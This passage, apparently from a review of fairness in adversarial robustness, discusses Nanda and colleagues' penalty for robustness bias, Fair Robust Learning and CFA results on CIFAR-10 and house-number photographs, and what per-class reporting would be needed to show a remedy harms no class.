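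Making the mean distances equal requires moving the threshold away from the point of equal accuracy, which raises the wide class's clean error to more than eight times that of the narrow one. Reducing robustness bias therefore harms another kind of fairness in this example. Nanda and colleagues say only that it "need not" do so, so their claim still holds. The classes in their drawing don't overlap, which leaves room to move the boundary without causing errors. In the bell-curve example the classes do overlap, and the classifier can adjust only its threshold. Deep networks have far more parameters to adjust, so the conflict in Tran and colleagues' face experiments may come from how those networks learned rather than from a limit set by the data.

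Nanda and colleagues also built a training penalty from their definition. It adds to the loss a multiple of

| share of the group's correct inputs farther than τ from the boundary − the same share for everyone else |

where τ is a chosen budget, the outer bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, and the first-order formula supplies the distances. They tried it on three networks for CIFAR-10 classes and three for the ethnic groups in UTKFace. The penalty brought the groups' distance curves closer together, for example those of cats and the other CIFAR-10 classes. This shows that different training on the same images can reduce robustness bias, so the data don't fix it completely.

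A smaller penalty can mean that the weaker group became more robust or that the others became less so. If 60% of one group's images and 80% of the others' lie farther from the boundary than the chosen distance, the penalty disappears when the weaker group rises to 80%, but also when everyone else falls to 60%. A network could also reduce the penalty by changing how steeply its outputs vary at the training images, which alters the estimated distances without necessarily moving the boundary. Nanda and colleagues present the results as distance curves and don't say whether the penalty reduced accuracy. They regard it as an obvious first attempt and leave better remedies to people who know the particular application.

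### Gains without a matching loss

A few experiments improved weak classes without an average loss elsewhere. In the clearest example, the 2026 study that softened the labels of hard images, both the hard and the easy classes of CIFAR-10 became more robust, with hardly any change in clean accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that fitting odd images harms nearby images. Reducing that harm makes room on both sides of a boundary, whereas moving the boundary only shifts room from one class to another.

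Fair Robust Learning had a similar effect on the photographs of house numbers. With weights and budgets together, the robust error of the worst class fell from 73.7% to 64.0%, the average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9%, and the average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7%. The other classes therefore also improved on average, although any one of them could have got worse. The baseline left more room for improvement here than on CIFAR-10. Seven of the nine other networks that Xu and colleagues trained on these photographs had a lower average clean error than the baseline, but only one of nine did on CIFAR-10. The classes in this dataset also differ in size, so some of the benefit may have come from correcting that imbalance.

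CFA is a more doubtful case. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 6.3 points and the average by 1.0. But it lowered average clean accuracy by 2.2 points, so users who never face an attack would get a less accurate classifier. CFA also averages the network's weights over training, which can improve robustness without any adjustment between classes.

Average and worst-class figures can't show whether a remedy harmed any class, because gains in other classes can mask a loss in one. Researchers would need to report clean accuracy and boundary distances for every class, before and after the remedy, from several training runs. They would also need to tune the baseline as carefully as the remedy and choose both checkpoints by the same rule. Otherwise a remedy can appear to help one class without harming the others simply because it was compared with a baseline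 that could have performed better.
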